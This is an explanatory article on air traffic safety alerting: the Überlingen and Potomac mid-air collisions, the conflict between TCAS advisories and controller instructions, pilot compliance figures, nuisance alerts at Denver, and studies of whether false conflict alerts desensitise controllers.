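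The order of events probably mattered too. The instructor had already ordered the descent when TCAS issued a climb advisory, and the BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. The pilots had no history of false advisories to make them sceptical, so this was not the cry-wolf effect.

### The controller's missing alert

The controller acted late because he had only just noticed the conflict. Zurich's own conflict alert would normally have appeared on his screens almost two minutes earlier. But technicians were reorganising the centre's airspace sectors that night, and 22 minutes before the collision they had switched his workstation to a backup mode in which the visual alert did not work.

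The controller knew that the backup mode raised the minimum distance between aircraft from five nautical miles to seven, but did not realise that it also removed the visual alert. A memorandum mentioned the backup mode without explaining that the alert would be lost, and neither controller on the night shift had read the written instructions. The system manager's spoken briefing did not mention the loss either, and nothing on the screen showed that the alert was off. The same kind of failure left an Ohio control room without alarms in 2003.

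An audible alert was still connected and sounded once, 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. Hearing it would probably have made little difference, because the controller had already told the Tupolev to descend, and his radar picture, which refreshed every 12 seconds, did not yet show that the Boeing was descending too.

The controller was also doing several people's work. The other controller on the shift had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. A delayed Airbus was approaching nearby Friedrichshafen airport, so the remaining controller had to move between two workstations with separate radio frequencies. He spent part of the last few minutes before the collision trying to telephone Friedrichshafen on a faulty backup line. When the Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent, the Airbus was calling on the other frequency.

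The BFU considered the backup mode good enough for safe operation, because controllers must be able to keep aircraft apart without a conflict alert. That standard is reasonable for a fully staffed centre. On the night of the collision, however, the alert was off without the controller's knowledge, and nothing else in the control room could have caught his oversight.

Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, did get a conflict alert 2 minutes and 8 seconds before the collision, and they tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. Technicians had disconnected the direct lines as part of the same work, and nobody had told Karlsruhe. The lines came back 55 seconds before the collision, but the Zurich controller did not answer. He was dealing with the two aircraft by then, and nobody had told him that the telephones were working again.

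Karlsruhe could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but its rules required controllers to coordinate with Zurich before intervening in Zurich's airspace. The BFU agreed that a broadcast would have caused confusion, and investigators could not establish whether either crew was listening to that frequency. A successful telephone call to Zurich would have had a better chance of working. For a normal descent to restore the required separation, the Zurich controller had to give the instruction within 25 seconds of Karlsruhe's alert, though a somewhat later instruction could still have prevented the collision.

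### The same contradiction over Japan

Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in much the same way. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller meant to tell another aircraft to descend but gave the instruction to Flight 907, a Boeing 747 climbing out of Tokyo. His instructor missed the mistake, according to the news story *JAL pilot, 2 controllers face charges over near-miss*. The 747's crew then received a TCAS advisory to climb, but the captain kept descending, as The Japan Times (2001) reported from the interim findings. The other jet, a DC-10, followed its TCAS advisory to descend.

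The instructor tried to correct the error by telling Flight 957 to climb, but there was no Flight 957 in the area. According to Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan*, the captain did not climb because he thought the engines were producing too little thrust and the aircraft might stall. A last-moment dive avoided the collision but injured 100 people on the 747. Investigators put the vertical gap between the aircraft at 20 to 60 metres.

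In both cases the pilots had begun to descend on a controller's instruction before TCAS told them to climb. Reversing the descent required a new decision, more thrust and time. The Japanese captain could see the other jet in daylight and steer under it, while the crews over Überlingen saw only lights and could not judge each other's height.

A controller who notices a conflict late will tend to speak at about the moment TCAS issues its advisories, so the timing of these contradictions is not just chance. A EUROCONTROL safety bulletin (2002), published the same month as the Überlingen collision, describes another case. Two aircraft were flying toward each other at 7,000 feet when a busy controller told one of them, a Boeing 737, to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the other aircraft to descend, so the coordinated advisory for the 737 was to climb. When two aircraft are level, TCAS may choose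 the direction from a difference of a few dozen feet, so a controller who doesn't know its choice could easily pick the opposite one.

### The rule that TCAS comes first

In 2002, the international rules did not make clear which instruction pilots should follow. One ICAO document allowed pilots to use their "best judgement", while another, mainly technical, document warned that they must avoid manoeuvring opposite to an advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller's instructions had priority.

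Japanese investigators published their final report on the 2001 Japan Airlines incident in July 2002, days after the Überlingen collision, and asked ICAO to make clear that TCAS takes precedence over controllers. Germany made a similar request in October. ICAO amended its regulations in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if the controller says otherwise. OPSGROUP explains that the exception is when a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall, would threaten the aircraft.

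A rule that pilots must always follow the controller over TCAS would also have prevented the Überlingen collision, since the Boeing would have stayed level. But it would weaken TCAS in the situation it exists for, when the controller has made a mistake or noticed too late. TCAS also has more recent data and coordinates both aircraft. Giving TCAS precedence lets each crew assume that the other is following its TCAS instruction, and every pilot who breaks that rule makes the assumption less safe.

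A matching rule bars controllers from trying to change an aircraft's path after its pilot reports a resolution advisory, until the pilot reports returning to the original clearance. ICAO already had this rule in 2002, but the rule depends on the controller hearing the pilot's report, so the BFU recommended sending advisories to controllers' displays automatically. The BFU also asked the Swiss authorities to show controllers when their conflict alert is unavailable, and to make the audible alert continue until someone acknowledges it.

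Engineers changed TCAS too. The version on both aircraft could reverse its advisories, for instance from "descend" to "climb", if a crew flew the wrong way, but only after the aircraft had swapped positions and were more than 100 feet apart in height. The Tupolev and the Boeing stayed at nearly the same height as they descended, so TCAS never reversed. Engineers had developed a change for this situation before the accident. In EUROCONTROL's simulation, TCAS with this change told the Boeing to climb, which would have prevented the collision if its crew had complied. The next version of TCAS, 7.1, improves the reversal logic and replaces the ambiguous "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off".

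### How often pilots comply

The most recent large measurement comes from *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022), a EUROCONTROL study based on radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. Summarising the results in *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski of EUROCONTROL report that pilots followed only 38% of resolution advisories over nine million flight hours. In 58% of cases, pilots did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Flying in the opposite direction alone accounted for 34%, according to IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal from the international federations of controllers and pilots.

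Many of these pilots were probably slow rather than defiant, because compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory. Even then, pilots were flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly, and 12 seconds is a long delay when the whole warning lasts about 35. Compliance was especially poor for the plain "climb" and "descend" advisories, the kind issued over Überlingen. FlightGlobal reports that it never exceeded 30%, however long these advisories lasted, and that up to 22% of reactions were in the opposite direction. About half the pilots failed to reach the required rate of climb or descent.

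Earlier EUROCONTROL figures, from about 800 incidents in one year, were much lower. An article carried by 50 Sky Shades reported that about 8% of crews, or one in twelve, made the Tupolev crew's mistake of doing the opposite of what TCAS called for. Another 17% climbed or descended at the wrong rate. The gap between 8% and 34% is too large to attribute simply to declining discipline, and differences in how the studies selected and classified cases may explain much of it. Radar also can't show why a pilot did not comply.

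Most of these encounters end safely because the aircraft would have missed each other anyway or the other crew's manoeuvre is enough. According to Blajev and Drozdowski in *TCAS RA not followed*, TCAS still cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and would cut it further if more pilots complied.

Some of the problem is training. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots practise the rarer advisories, such as those that make two flight paths cross, only about 30% of the time. Airbus now offers a function that helps crews fly the manoeuvre through the autopilot or the guidance on their instruments. This is useful for pilots who are willing to follow an advisory but slow or imprecise. Airbus also describes a function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace, which lead pilots to doubt the system.

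### Nuisance advisories at Denver

Denver International Airport has two parallel runways only 2,600 feet apart. After a building project there ended in 2004, aircraft approaching side by side began to receive large numbers of nuisance alerts from TCAS, even though they were where they should be. According to FAA (2022), TCAS does not account for the separation standard that controllers use for these approaches, particularly when pilots are keeping apart by sight. Denver's elevation of about 5,300 feet makes this worse, because TCAS warns earlier at higher altitudes.

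A crew that climbs or descends to obey a resolution advisory close to landing may end up with an unstable approach, as NBAA (2023) reports has happened at Denver. A pilot can avoid this by switching TCAS to a mode that gives only traffic advisories. In 2022, United, Southwest and Delta let their pilots decide whether to do so, while American's pilots said they had to leave resolution advisories on, according to The Colorado Sun (2022). Crews chose the restricted mode on about 17% of flights while turning toward the final approach, AIN (2022) reports.

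Switching the advisories off is arguably better than leaving them on and ignoring them, because pilots then don't see dozens of wrong advisories and keep the habit of obeying every one they hear. OPSGROUP warns that Denver's nuisance alerts may desensitise crews, and a desensitised crew is less likely to obey advisories at other airports too.

But the restricted mode also removes protection when an aircraft overshoots its turn and crosses into the neighbouring approach path. A crew in this mode will hear "traffic, traffic" but get no instruction. A crew that abandons its landing must also remember to switch the advisories back on at one of the busiest moments of the flight. American's policy avoids both problems, but it leads to more needless manoeuvres and perhaps more doubt about TCAS.

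The FAA has tried to reduce the nuisance advisories themselves. In June 2019, controllers began keeping aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically as they turned toward the two runways. This reduced advisories during the turn, but those on the final approach increased, so the overall rate hardly changed. The FAA's *Planned Implementation of 3° Lateral Offset Approaches Serving Runway 16R* then announced an approach to one runway angled three degrees away from the usual course. The angle keeps the aircraft farther apart until they are near the ground, so crews should have less reason to switch the advisories off.

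## The Potomac collision of 2025 and its conflict alert

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The controller's conflict alert worked, unlike at Überlingen, where the controller had lost his visual alert without knowing it. The Washington alert began 26 seconds before impact, and about six seconds later the controller called the helicopter. He asked its crew whether they had the jet in sight, but the rules called for him to warn both crews and, if feasible, give an instruction to turn, climb or descend.

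### The last two minutes

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed both flights in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The jet was approaching the main runway from the south. About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked its crew to land on the shorter runway 33, which would leave a gap for departures from the main runway. The crew accepted, though the crew ahead of them had declined the same request. To reach runway 33, the jet had to swing right and then turn left across the river. The helicopter was flying south along the river on Route 4, a charted helicopter route that crossed the approach to runway 33.

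Almost two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about a jet "circling" to runway 33. Poor radio reception cut out the word "circling", so the crew did not hear that the jet would turn towards their route. The jet was still 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aircraft approaching from the south in the dark. The instructor pilot, who was handling the radio, replied that he had the traffic in sight and asked for *visual separation*, in which one pilot watches another aircraft and keeps clear of it. The controller approved the request.

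| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 | Conflict alert begins; controller is talking to another helicopter |
| 20 | Controller asks the Black Hawk crew whether they have the jet in sight; the alert is audible behind his voice |
| 19 | TCAS in the jet: "traffic, traffic" |
| 17 | Controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet; one of its pilots presses a microphone switch and blocks most of the message |
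| 15 | Instructor says he has an aircraft in sight and asks for visual separation again; controller approves |
| 7 | Conflict alert stops |
| 6 | Instructor tells the pilot to come left, and says he thinks that is why the controller was asking |
| 1 | Jet's pilots pull up sharply |
| 0 | Conflict alert starts again; the aircraft collide at about 278 feet |

The aircraft were 1.6 miles apart when the alert began, according to Soper (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation by the head of the investigation's air traffic control group. The instructor's last remark suggests he took the controller's question as a hint that the helicopter had drifted too far towards the middle of the river. He apparently did not know that a jet was about to hit them.

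The alert's seven-second pause came at a bad time, after the controller had turned to another airliner. Someone could have taken the silence to mean that the helicopter had moved clear, which it had not, but nothing in the record shows that the controller did.

### One alert for three kinds of conflict

The conflict alerts on the tower's radar display come from software with three independent algorithms, which look for linear, manoeuvre and proximity conflicts. A linear conflict is between aircraft that keep flying straight, a manoeuvre conflict involves a turn or other change of path, and a proximity conflict means that two aircraft are already close. Some of the algorithms predict where the aircraft will go, while others use only their current positions. Any one of the three can set off the alert.

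The controller gets the same alert whichever algorithm triggers it. A tone sounds, the letters "CA" flash beside both aircraft, and the pair appears in a list at the top left of the screen. The controller then has to work out how serious the conflict is from the radar picture, the view through the window and what the pilots have said.

This sameness is a design choice, and an FAA manager testified that available software improvements could give each algorithm its own colour or sound. That would help only partly, because the type of conflict is a poor guide to its severity. Aircraft can be too close both when they have just passed each other and when they are about to collide. A controller needs to know how many seconds are left and how near the aircraft will come. TCAS already makes a similar distinction between "traffic, traffic" and an instruction to climb or descend.

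### How routine the alert was

In the 30 minutes before the collision, conflict alerts were audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions. A single alert can last through several transmissions, so there were fewer than 18 separate alerts. Radar replays of the final 18 minutes show five activations, or roughly one every four minutes. Controllers at the tower called the alerts "pretty common" and said they often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths or continued after a controller had dealt with the problem. The NTSB also cites a 2007 FAA study in which most conflict alerts were nuisance alerts.

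The controller reacted fairly quickly after the alert, which weakens the case for blaming the cry-wolf effect. He spent part of the six seconds finishing an exchange with a medical helicopter 16 miles away. In a study of experienced tower controllers that the NTSB cites, average detection times for abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. He also recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan, so the alert may not have prompted him.

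Two other people in the tower might have helped. The assistant controller heard the alert while writing down what the helicopters were doing. The supervisor saw the collision but did not remember the alert. The NTSB attributes his reduced alertness to complacency and to more than two hours in the position without a break, but frequent alerts could also have contributed.

The alerts may also have affected what the controller did rather than how fast he did it. Wilson (2026), who headed the investigation's human-performance group for air traffic control, lists desensitisation as "a concern" in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The evidence supports no stronger claim. If most alerts at an airport come from aircraft whose pilots can see each other, it is natural for a controller to respond to another alert by asking a pilot "do you have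 him in sight?"

### Why the question failed

An FAA controller who believes two aircraft are dangerously close must issue a *safety alert*. The alert begins with the words "traffic alert", gives the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, ends with a manoeuvre and the word "immediately". Before the Potomac collision, the controller gave neither crew a safety alert, and he never told the jet's crew about the helicopter. He had meant to tell them after his first call to the helicopter, but other tasks came up.

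The NTSB thinks the controller asked a question instead of issuing a safety alert because it took less mental effort. For an alert, he would have had to work out the jet's direction and distance from the helicopter and choose an escape manoeuvre, while handling a dozen aircraft. He also had reason to expect a yes, since the instructor had already promised to keep clear.

A check on a warning helps only if it can show whether the warning is true, and asking the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight could not. The instructor had already reported the jet in sight when it was 6.5 miles away among several other sets of lights, and the NTSB concludes that he had never positively identified it. Another Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported distant traffic in sight before he had actually seen it. The question also left out the jet's position, so a crew watching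 the wrong aircraft had no way to discover the mistake. The crew would probably answer yes whether or not the helicopter was in danger, and getting that answer took five of the remaining 20 seconds.

The instruction to pass behind the jet was better, but it also depended on the helicopter crew looking at the right aircraft, which a direct order to turn would not have. An order to the jet might have been better still, because the jet's cockpit recorder picked up the controller's calls to the helicopter, while the helicopter's reception was poor. Nineteen seconds before the collision, the jet was at 448 feet. If it had levelled off there, it would have passed about 170 feet above the point of impact. Any delay in reacting would have reduced that gap, so the NTSB is right to say only that a safety alert "could" have prevented the collision.

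### The route, the workload and visual separation

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach and its failure to review the route. It also includes the missing safety alerts, which the NTSB attributes to workload and the lack of a process for assessing risk during a shift. It does not cite the design of the conflict alert as a cause.

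Route 4 dated from 1986, and Soper notes that the FAA never set up procedures to keep helicopters on the route apart from aircraft using runway 33. Even a helicopter that followed the chart exactly could have passed only 75 feet below a landing jet, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. The Black Hawk was above the route's 200-foot limit. The NTSB blames this on the Army's failure to make pilots aware of how inaccurate a barometric altimeter can be and still meet its standards.

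Tower controllers knew of the danger. After a near-collision at the same spot in 2013, they formed a working group that proposed moving or removing the route, but the FAA did not act. The group also wanted "hot spots" marked on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used that term only for hazards on the ground.

From October 2021 to December 2024, planes and helicopters in the area came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month. These roughly 15,000 encounters without a collision can't rule out a collision risk of 1 in 100,000 per encounter, which is enough to justify a go-around on the hypothetical costs used earlier. They would still have convinced many people that the system worked.

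Visual separation made these encounters acceptable under the rules because it removed the minimum distance between aircraft. The controller would otherwise have had to keep the jet and the helicopter at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. Visual separation also weakened the conflict alert, because the software cannot detect whether a pilot is watching the right aircraft. On radar, a helicopter whose pilot is about to pass safely behind a jet can look much like one whose pilot has not seen the jet. The low share of useful alerts was therefore partly a result of how the FAA ran the airspace, and better software alone would not have fixed it.

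Controllers had reasons for relying on visual separation. The NTSB accepts that always applying the standard distances would probably have forced helicopters to hold and jets to go around frequently, adding to the workload. The tower was already struggling with traffic. Of the 16 arrivals between 8:15 p.m. and the collision, nine followed the previous aircraft by less than the four miles the tower had requested. The controller was sending jets to runway 33 because of this tight spacing.

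He was also doing two jobs, one for planes and one for helicopters. Twelve aircraft were on his frequencies 90 seconds before the collision, and there were 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes. He had felt "a little overwhelmed" some 10 to 15 minutes earlier and thought about asking for a second controller, but then a helicopter left the area. Staff were available to split the work, which would have left him with seven planes and given a colleague the five helicopters.

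Some controllers preferred to combine the two jobs because they then didn't have to coordinate with a second controller. According to Soper, the tower's rule on the separate helicopter position had also softened, from "must be open" in 2016 to "should normally be decombined" in 2024. On the day of the collision, a separate controller handled helicopters for less than an hour and a half.

The route looks like the most important of these causes. Moving it would have prevented this collision whatever the controller did or the pilots saw. A better conflict alert might also have prevented it, but it would have had to change an overloaded controller's decision within a few seconds.

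### Why the jet's crew got no instruction

The jet's TCAS detected the helicopter, but at less than 450 feet the jet was too low for a resolution advisory. These advisories have a height limit because an instruction to descend so near the ground could cause a crash, and because aircraft near airports often fly close together on purpose. The crew got only a traffic advisory, and their airline's manual did not let them manoeuvre on that alone.

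The jet's pilots had little chance of spotting the helicopter. It was straight ahead and 200 feet lower, it appeared almost motionless, and for nine seconds after the advisory it was surrounded by city lights. The captain was turning onto the final approach while the first officer monitored the approach and a plane taking off from the crossing runway. They could also hear the controller ask the helicopter's crew about "the CRJ", their own type of jet, and then approve visual separation. That may have reassured them, but the recorder captured no discussion of it.

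Many of the airline's pilots told investigators they did not know the height below which TCAS stops giving resolution advisories. A pilot who expects a "climb" instruction from TCAS when the danger is serious could easily take its absence to mean that the danger is not serious. It is not known whether this crew did so.

Newer equipment would have given the jet's crew earlier and more specific warnings. In the NTSB's simulations, ACAS Xa, a successor to TCAS, alerted the crew about eight seconds earlier. When the investigators also lowered the height limit, it gave instructions for avoiding the helicopter and reduced the risk of collision by more than 90%. NTSB (2026) also describes a simulation of ADS-B In, which receives the positions of nearby traffic by radio. It gave the crew 59 seconds' notice, along with the helicopter's position: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending."

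The helicopter crew had tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision. But Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets when flying low on these routes, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' audio.

A lower height limit for TCAS would also produce more advisories during landing, some of them unnecessary. Ground receivers were already recording about 15 resolution advisories a month within ten nautical miles of the airport. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's (2026) summary of a bill on the subject includes false and nuisance alerts among the matters to consider alongside the NTSB's simulations. The simulations reproduced a real collision, so they show the benefit of a lower limit much better than they show how many unnecessary alerts it would cause on ordinary approaches.

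### What the NTSB asked for in 2006 and 2026

The NTSB had asked the FAA to redesign the conflict alert almost two decades earlier. Its letter to the FAA, *Safety Recommendation* (2006), draws on ten accidents in which aircraft flew into terrain or obstacles and one collision between two small planes. The collision killed three people near El Cajon, California, in February 2006. Beforehand, a conflict alert flashed on controllers' screens for about 40 seconds. Its tone sounded twice and can be heard behind one controller's voice on the recording. All three controllers who should have noticed the alert said they had neither seen nor heard it.

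Controllers in these cases repeatedly blamed nuisance alarms. The alert tone also normally stopped after five seconds, even if no one had reacted. The NTSB asked for conflict and low-altitude alerts that would "reliably capture and direct controller attention", and suggested that the tone continue until the controller clicked on the aircraft. It separately asked the FAA to reduce unwarranted low-altitude alerts but not unwarranted conflict alerts, which is surprising because controllers had complained about both.

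In its 2026 letter to the FAA, the NTSB addresses a different failure, asking for "more salient and meaningful alerts" based on the severity of the conflict, followed by training in their use. Making controllers click to stop the tone might have helped at El Cajon, where nobody noticed the alert. In Washington, the controller was already talking to the helicopter, so a click would only have added a task. He needed a signal that this conflict was far more urgent than the others that evening.

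A severity scale works only if its highest level is rare, and the traffic data suggest that it could be. From 2018 to 2025, helicopters on Route 4 and the adjoining Route 1 came within 500 feet of an arriving or departing plane 5.6 times a month on average. An alert reserved for encounters that close would sound about once every five days. Real software would have to predict these encounters, so the alert would sound more often, but probably still far less than once every four minutes.

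### How the FAA responded

The FAA's first replies appeared on 18 May 2026. The Air Current reports that the agency said it had fully addressed seven of the recommendations and would fully address more than half by the end of 2027. It said only that it was "reviewing" or "evaluating" many others, and it promised an update on all of them by 31 May 2027. The article mentions no specific plan for the conflict alert.

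FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told senators the next day that 19 recommendations were in progress, according to AIN's *FAA Progresses on NTSB Recs in Midair Investigation, but Much To Do* (2026). Where the FAA chose a different approach from the NTSB's, he called it "an alternative means of compliance". Equipment that detects when one radio message has blocked another, as happened 17 seconds before the collision, cannot run on the FAA's old copper wiring. Bedford expected deploying it to take three years, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements*.

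In September the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 replies "unacceptable", Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*. Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations* explains that this rating can mean the FAA disagreed, offered an inadequate alternative or took too long. The NTSB's public comments focused on the FAA's failure to commit to requiring ADS-B In, so it is unclear how the NTSB rated the reply about conflict alerts.

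At the end of March 2026, the FAA suspended visual separation between helicopters and planes around busier airports, AIN reports, so controllers there must now use radar to keep them a set distance apart. This may be the FAA's most important step for the conflict alert, though the agency took it for another reason. If controllers can handle radar separation without being overloaded, fewer helicopters will pass close to jets with permission, and a larger share of the remaining alerts should be true, even if the software stays the same.

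## Whether false alerts make controllers ignore true ones

In the best study of working controllers, the many alerts they left unanswered did not appear to be true ones. Even a perfect controller will leave many alerts unanswered where many are false. Laboratory experiments do find a cry-wolf effect, in which people who get many false alerts start to ignore all of them. This would be a natural response for controllers who hear a conflict alert every four minutes, as in Washington before the Potomac collision.

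### How controllers respond to alerts

In 2006, after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna, FAA managers asked the agency's researchers to study how controllers respond to alerts. For *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (2007), Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai collected about a week of records from 22 facilities, containing 36,705 conflict alerts. They chose mainly the hours and sectors (blocks of airspace each handled by one controller or a small team) with the most alerts. They then listened to radio and telephone recordings from the five minutes before and after each alert.

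The final sample had 607 conflict alerts, 231 from five en route centres and 376 from terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. The researchers list 17 terminal facilities, but two contributed no alerts because the recordings were missing or unusable. The researchers counted any call that addressed the conflict as a response, even if the controller only told a pilot where the other aircraft was.

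| | En route | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts examined | 231 | 376 |
| Controller made no response | 62% | 44% |
| Controller had responded before the alert | about 25% | about 37% |
| Researchers' estimate of nuisance or unnecessary alerts | 87% | 81% |

The figures for early responses are approximate because they assume that the overall rate, with 67% of responses coming before the alert, holds for both kinds of facility. By adding these early responses to the unanswered alerts, the researchers estimated that 81% to 87% of alerts gave controllers no useful information. A year later, in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) called only the 62% and 44% of alerts that went unanswered unnecessary.

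The NTSB's Potomac report cites the 2007 study as evidence that most conflict alerts are nuisance alerts. For terminal airspace, which includes towers like Washington's, only the study's higher estimate supports this, because the lower one is 44%. The study's abstract reports that most alerts got no response, but it counts conflict alerts and low-altitude warnings together. Of the conflict alerts alone, 51% got no response.

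Many of the unanswered alerts probably needed no answer. About half the aircraft involved were on military, training or similar flights, whose movements controllers had often agreed in advance. Other alerts were too short to be useful. The researchers estimate that a controller's response takes at least 20 seconds to have any effect, but 31% of en route alerts ended within 12 seconds and 36% of terminal alerts within 15.

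When controllers first responded after the alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for telling a pilot about the other aircraft and 88 seconds for an instruction. Allendoerfer and colleagues think controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed, though the delays could also be a sign of the cry-wolf effect. Only three aircraft got a first response that came after the alert and was an instruction clearly aimed at the conflict. For those three, the median delay was four seconds, which suggests that controllers could still recognise an urgent alert.

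The researchers also checked a larger set of 1,573 conflict alerts against the FAA's records of operational errors, in which a controller lets aircraft get closer than the rules allow, and found no matches. The study therefore contains no case in which a controller ignored an alert and serious results followed. Its warning that nuisance alerts desensitise controllers is based on research in other fields.

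### Whether the unanswered alerts were true

Researchers testing for the cry-wolf effect have to separate true alerts from false ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues did this for 495 conflict alerts in en route airspace in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009). A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), describes their method, based on radar tracks from five facilities. They classed an alert as true if the aircraft were about to lose the required separation. They counted a change in an aircraft's path as a response, and recorded how long the response took and whether the aircraft lost separation. If an aircraft had turned away in time, they had to judge what would have happened without the turn to decide whether the alert was true.

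By this standard, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. Centres with more false alerts also had more unanswered alerts. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Losses of separation were no more common at those centres.

A low response rate is a sign of the cry-wolf effect only if controllers ignore some true alerts. If they responded to every true alert and no false ones, they would ignore 28% of alerts at a centre where 28% were false and 58% at a centre where 58% were false. The second centre would look more careless, although its controllers had made no mistakes.

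The researchers explain their result by noting that controllers often saw a conflict coming and changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. Because they did not need to trust the alert, a history of false alerts had little chance to affect what they did.

Anticipation also helps explain why Wickens and colleagues classed 45% of alerts as false while the FAA team classed up to 87% as unnecessary. A controller may tell a pilot to turn, and the alert may sound before the turn shows up on radar. Wickens and colleagues would probably count that alert as true because the aircraft had been heading for a loss of separation. The FAA team would count it as unnecessary because the controller had already dealt with the problem.

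The result is reassuring about ordinary en route traffic, but it compares only five facilities. None had few false alerts, so the result can't show how controllers would behave if nearly all their alerts were true. Controllers were also less able to anticipate conflicts that were hard to picture from the aircraft's paths. For these, they depended more on the system to warn them but complied less when it did. These conflicts deserve more study than the average conflict because they are where controllers most need the alert.

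### A centre where almost every alert was false

Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, studied a much less reliable system in West Africa. It produced 315 conflict alerts between January and November 2023. Three controllers, two of them with more than 20 years' experience, checked how many aircraft each alert involved and whether the aircraft were closer together than the minimum distance. On these criteria, 313 alerts (99.4%) were false, although the paper gives the rate as 99.9% in its summary and 99.99% in its results.

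Most of these were false alarms in the strict sense, since there was no second aircraft to hit. The system combines radar positions with positions that aircraft broadcast by radio. In 229 cases, it failed to merge the two, treated one aircraft as two in the same place, and sounded the alert. Another 29 alerts came from pairs of false positions, with no real aircraft involved.

The other 55 false alerts each involved two real aircraft that were far enough apart. Diack and colleagues mainly blame controllers for closing an aircraft's electronic flight record before it had left their airspace, probably to reduce their workload. In one example, an alert sounded when an aircraft was leaving at 37,000 feet as another entered at 36,000, even though 1,000 feet was enough separation. Controllers knew that closing the record early could cause false alerts.

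In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 said false alerts increased their workload and 10 said they reduced their awareness of the traffic. Seven said they usually suppressed the alerts because there were so many, while the other 19 said they analysed each one before acknowledging it. The complaints about workload are a little surprising, because the centre averaged only about one alert a day. The alerts may have come in clusters during busy periods, or the survey's yes-or-no questions may have exaggerated the burden.

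The researchers recorded no incidents, possibly because controllers relied on other, more accurate alerts to spot conflicts early. They did not measure controllers' response times, and two true alerts in 11 months were too few to compare responses to true and false ones. Controllers at the centre worked safely for almost a year with a nearly useless conflict alert, but the study does not show what would happen if they needed it.

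Operators sometimes suppress alerts, a form of the cry-wolf effect that studies of response times can miss. Allendoerfer and colleagues report that accident investigators in the 1990s found that someone at an American facility had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. In *ATC Signaling Systems*, Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020) report that a gas alarm on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had been inhibited for a year before the 2010 disaster so that false alarms would not wake the crew. Controllers at Tokyo's Haneda airport also distrusted a runway warning system.

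### What laboratory experiments find

In experiments, false alarms fairly reliably make people slower to respond (Dixon and colleagues) or less willing to respond at all (Manzey and colleagues, when students could not check the alarms). Even a modest share of false alerts can have an effect. When Wickens and Colcombe lowered the alert threshold, the false share rose from 22% to 28% of all alerts, and student pilots complied less. They tested each threshold in a separate experiment, so other differences between the experiments may explain part of the drop in compliance. But 28% was the lowest false share at any centre in the 2009 field study, where controllers showed no cry-wolf effect even at 58%, so the share of false alerts can't be the whole explanation.

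Experimental results are less consistent on the effect on other work. The student pilots tested by Wickens and Colcombe steered better with the lower threshold, but in experiments for a doctoral dissertation, Colcombe found that aids with more false alarms led to worse steering and less accurate working memory. Ruskin and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Rovira and Parasuraman in which both false alarms and misses seriously harmed professional controllers' performance.

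Hospitals provide some evidence from real work. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite research in which anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of alarms in operating rooms. As with unanswered conflict alerts, this figure alone does not show that anyone ignored a true alarm. But in another study they cite, hospital staff said that they no longer responded to every alarm because there were so many, and that they sometimes missed critical ones.

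### Why controllers may differ from students

Controllers can compare an alert with the radar picture, the aircraft's altitudes and what they have told the pilots, which is probably the main difference. When Manzey and colleagues let students check the raw data, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. A controller who is already following both aircraft may need only a glance to check.

Looking for conflicts is also the controller's main job. Wickens and Colcombe told their student pilots to prioritize steering slightly over detecting conflicts, so the alert interrupted the more important task. Ruskin and colleagues attribute the field result to controllers' professionalism and constant engagement, and say false alerts may even improve awareness of the traffic. Professionalism seems a weak explanation by itself, because hospital staff are professionals too.

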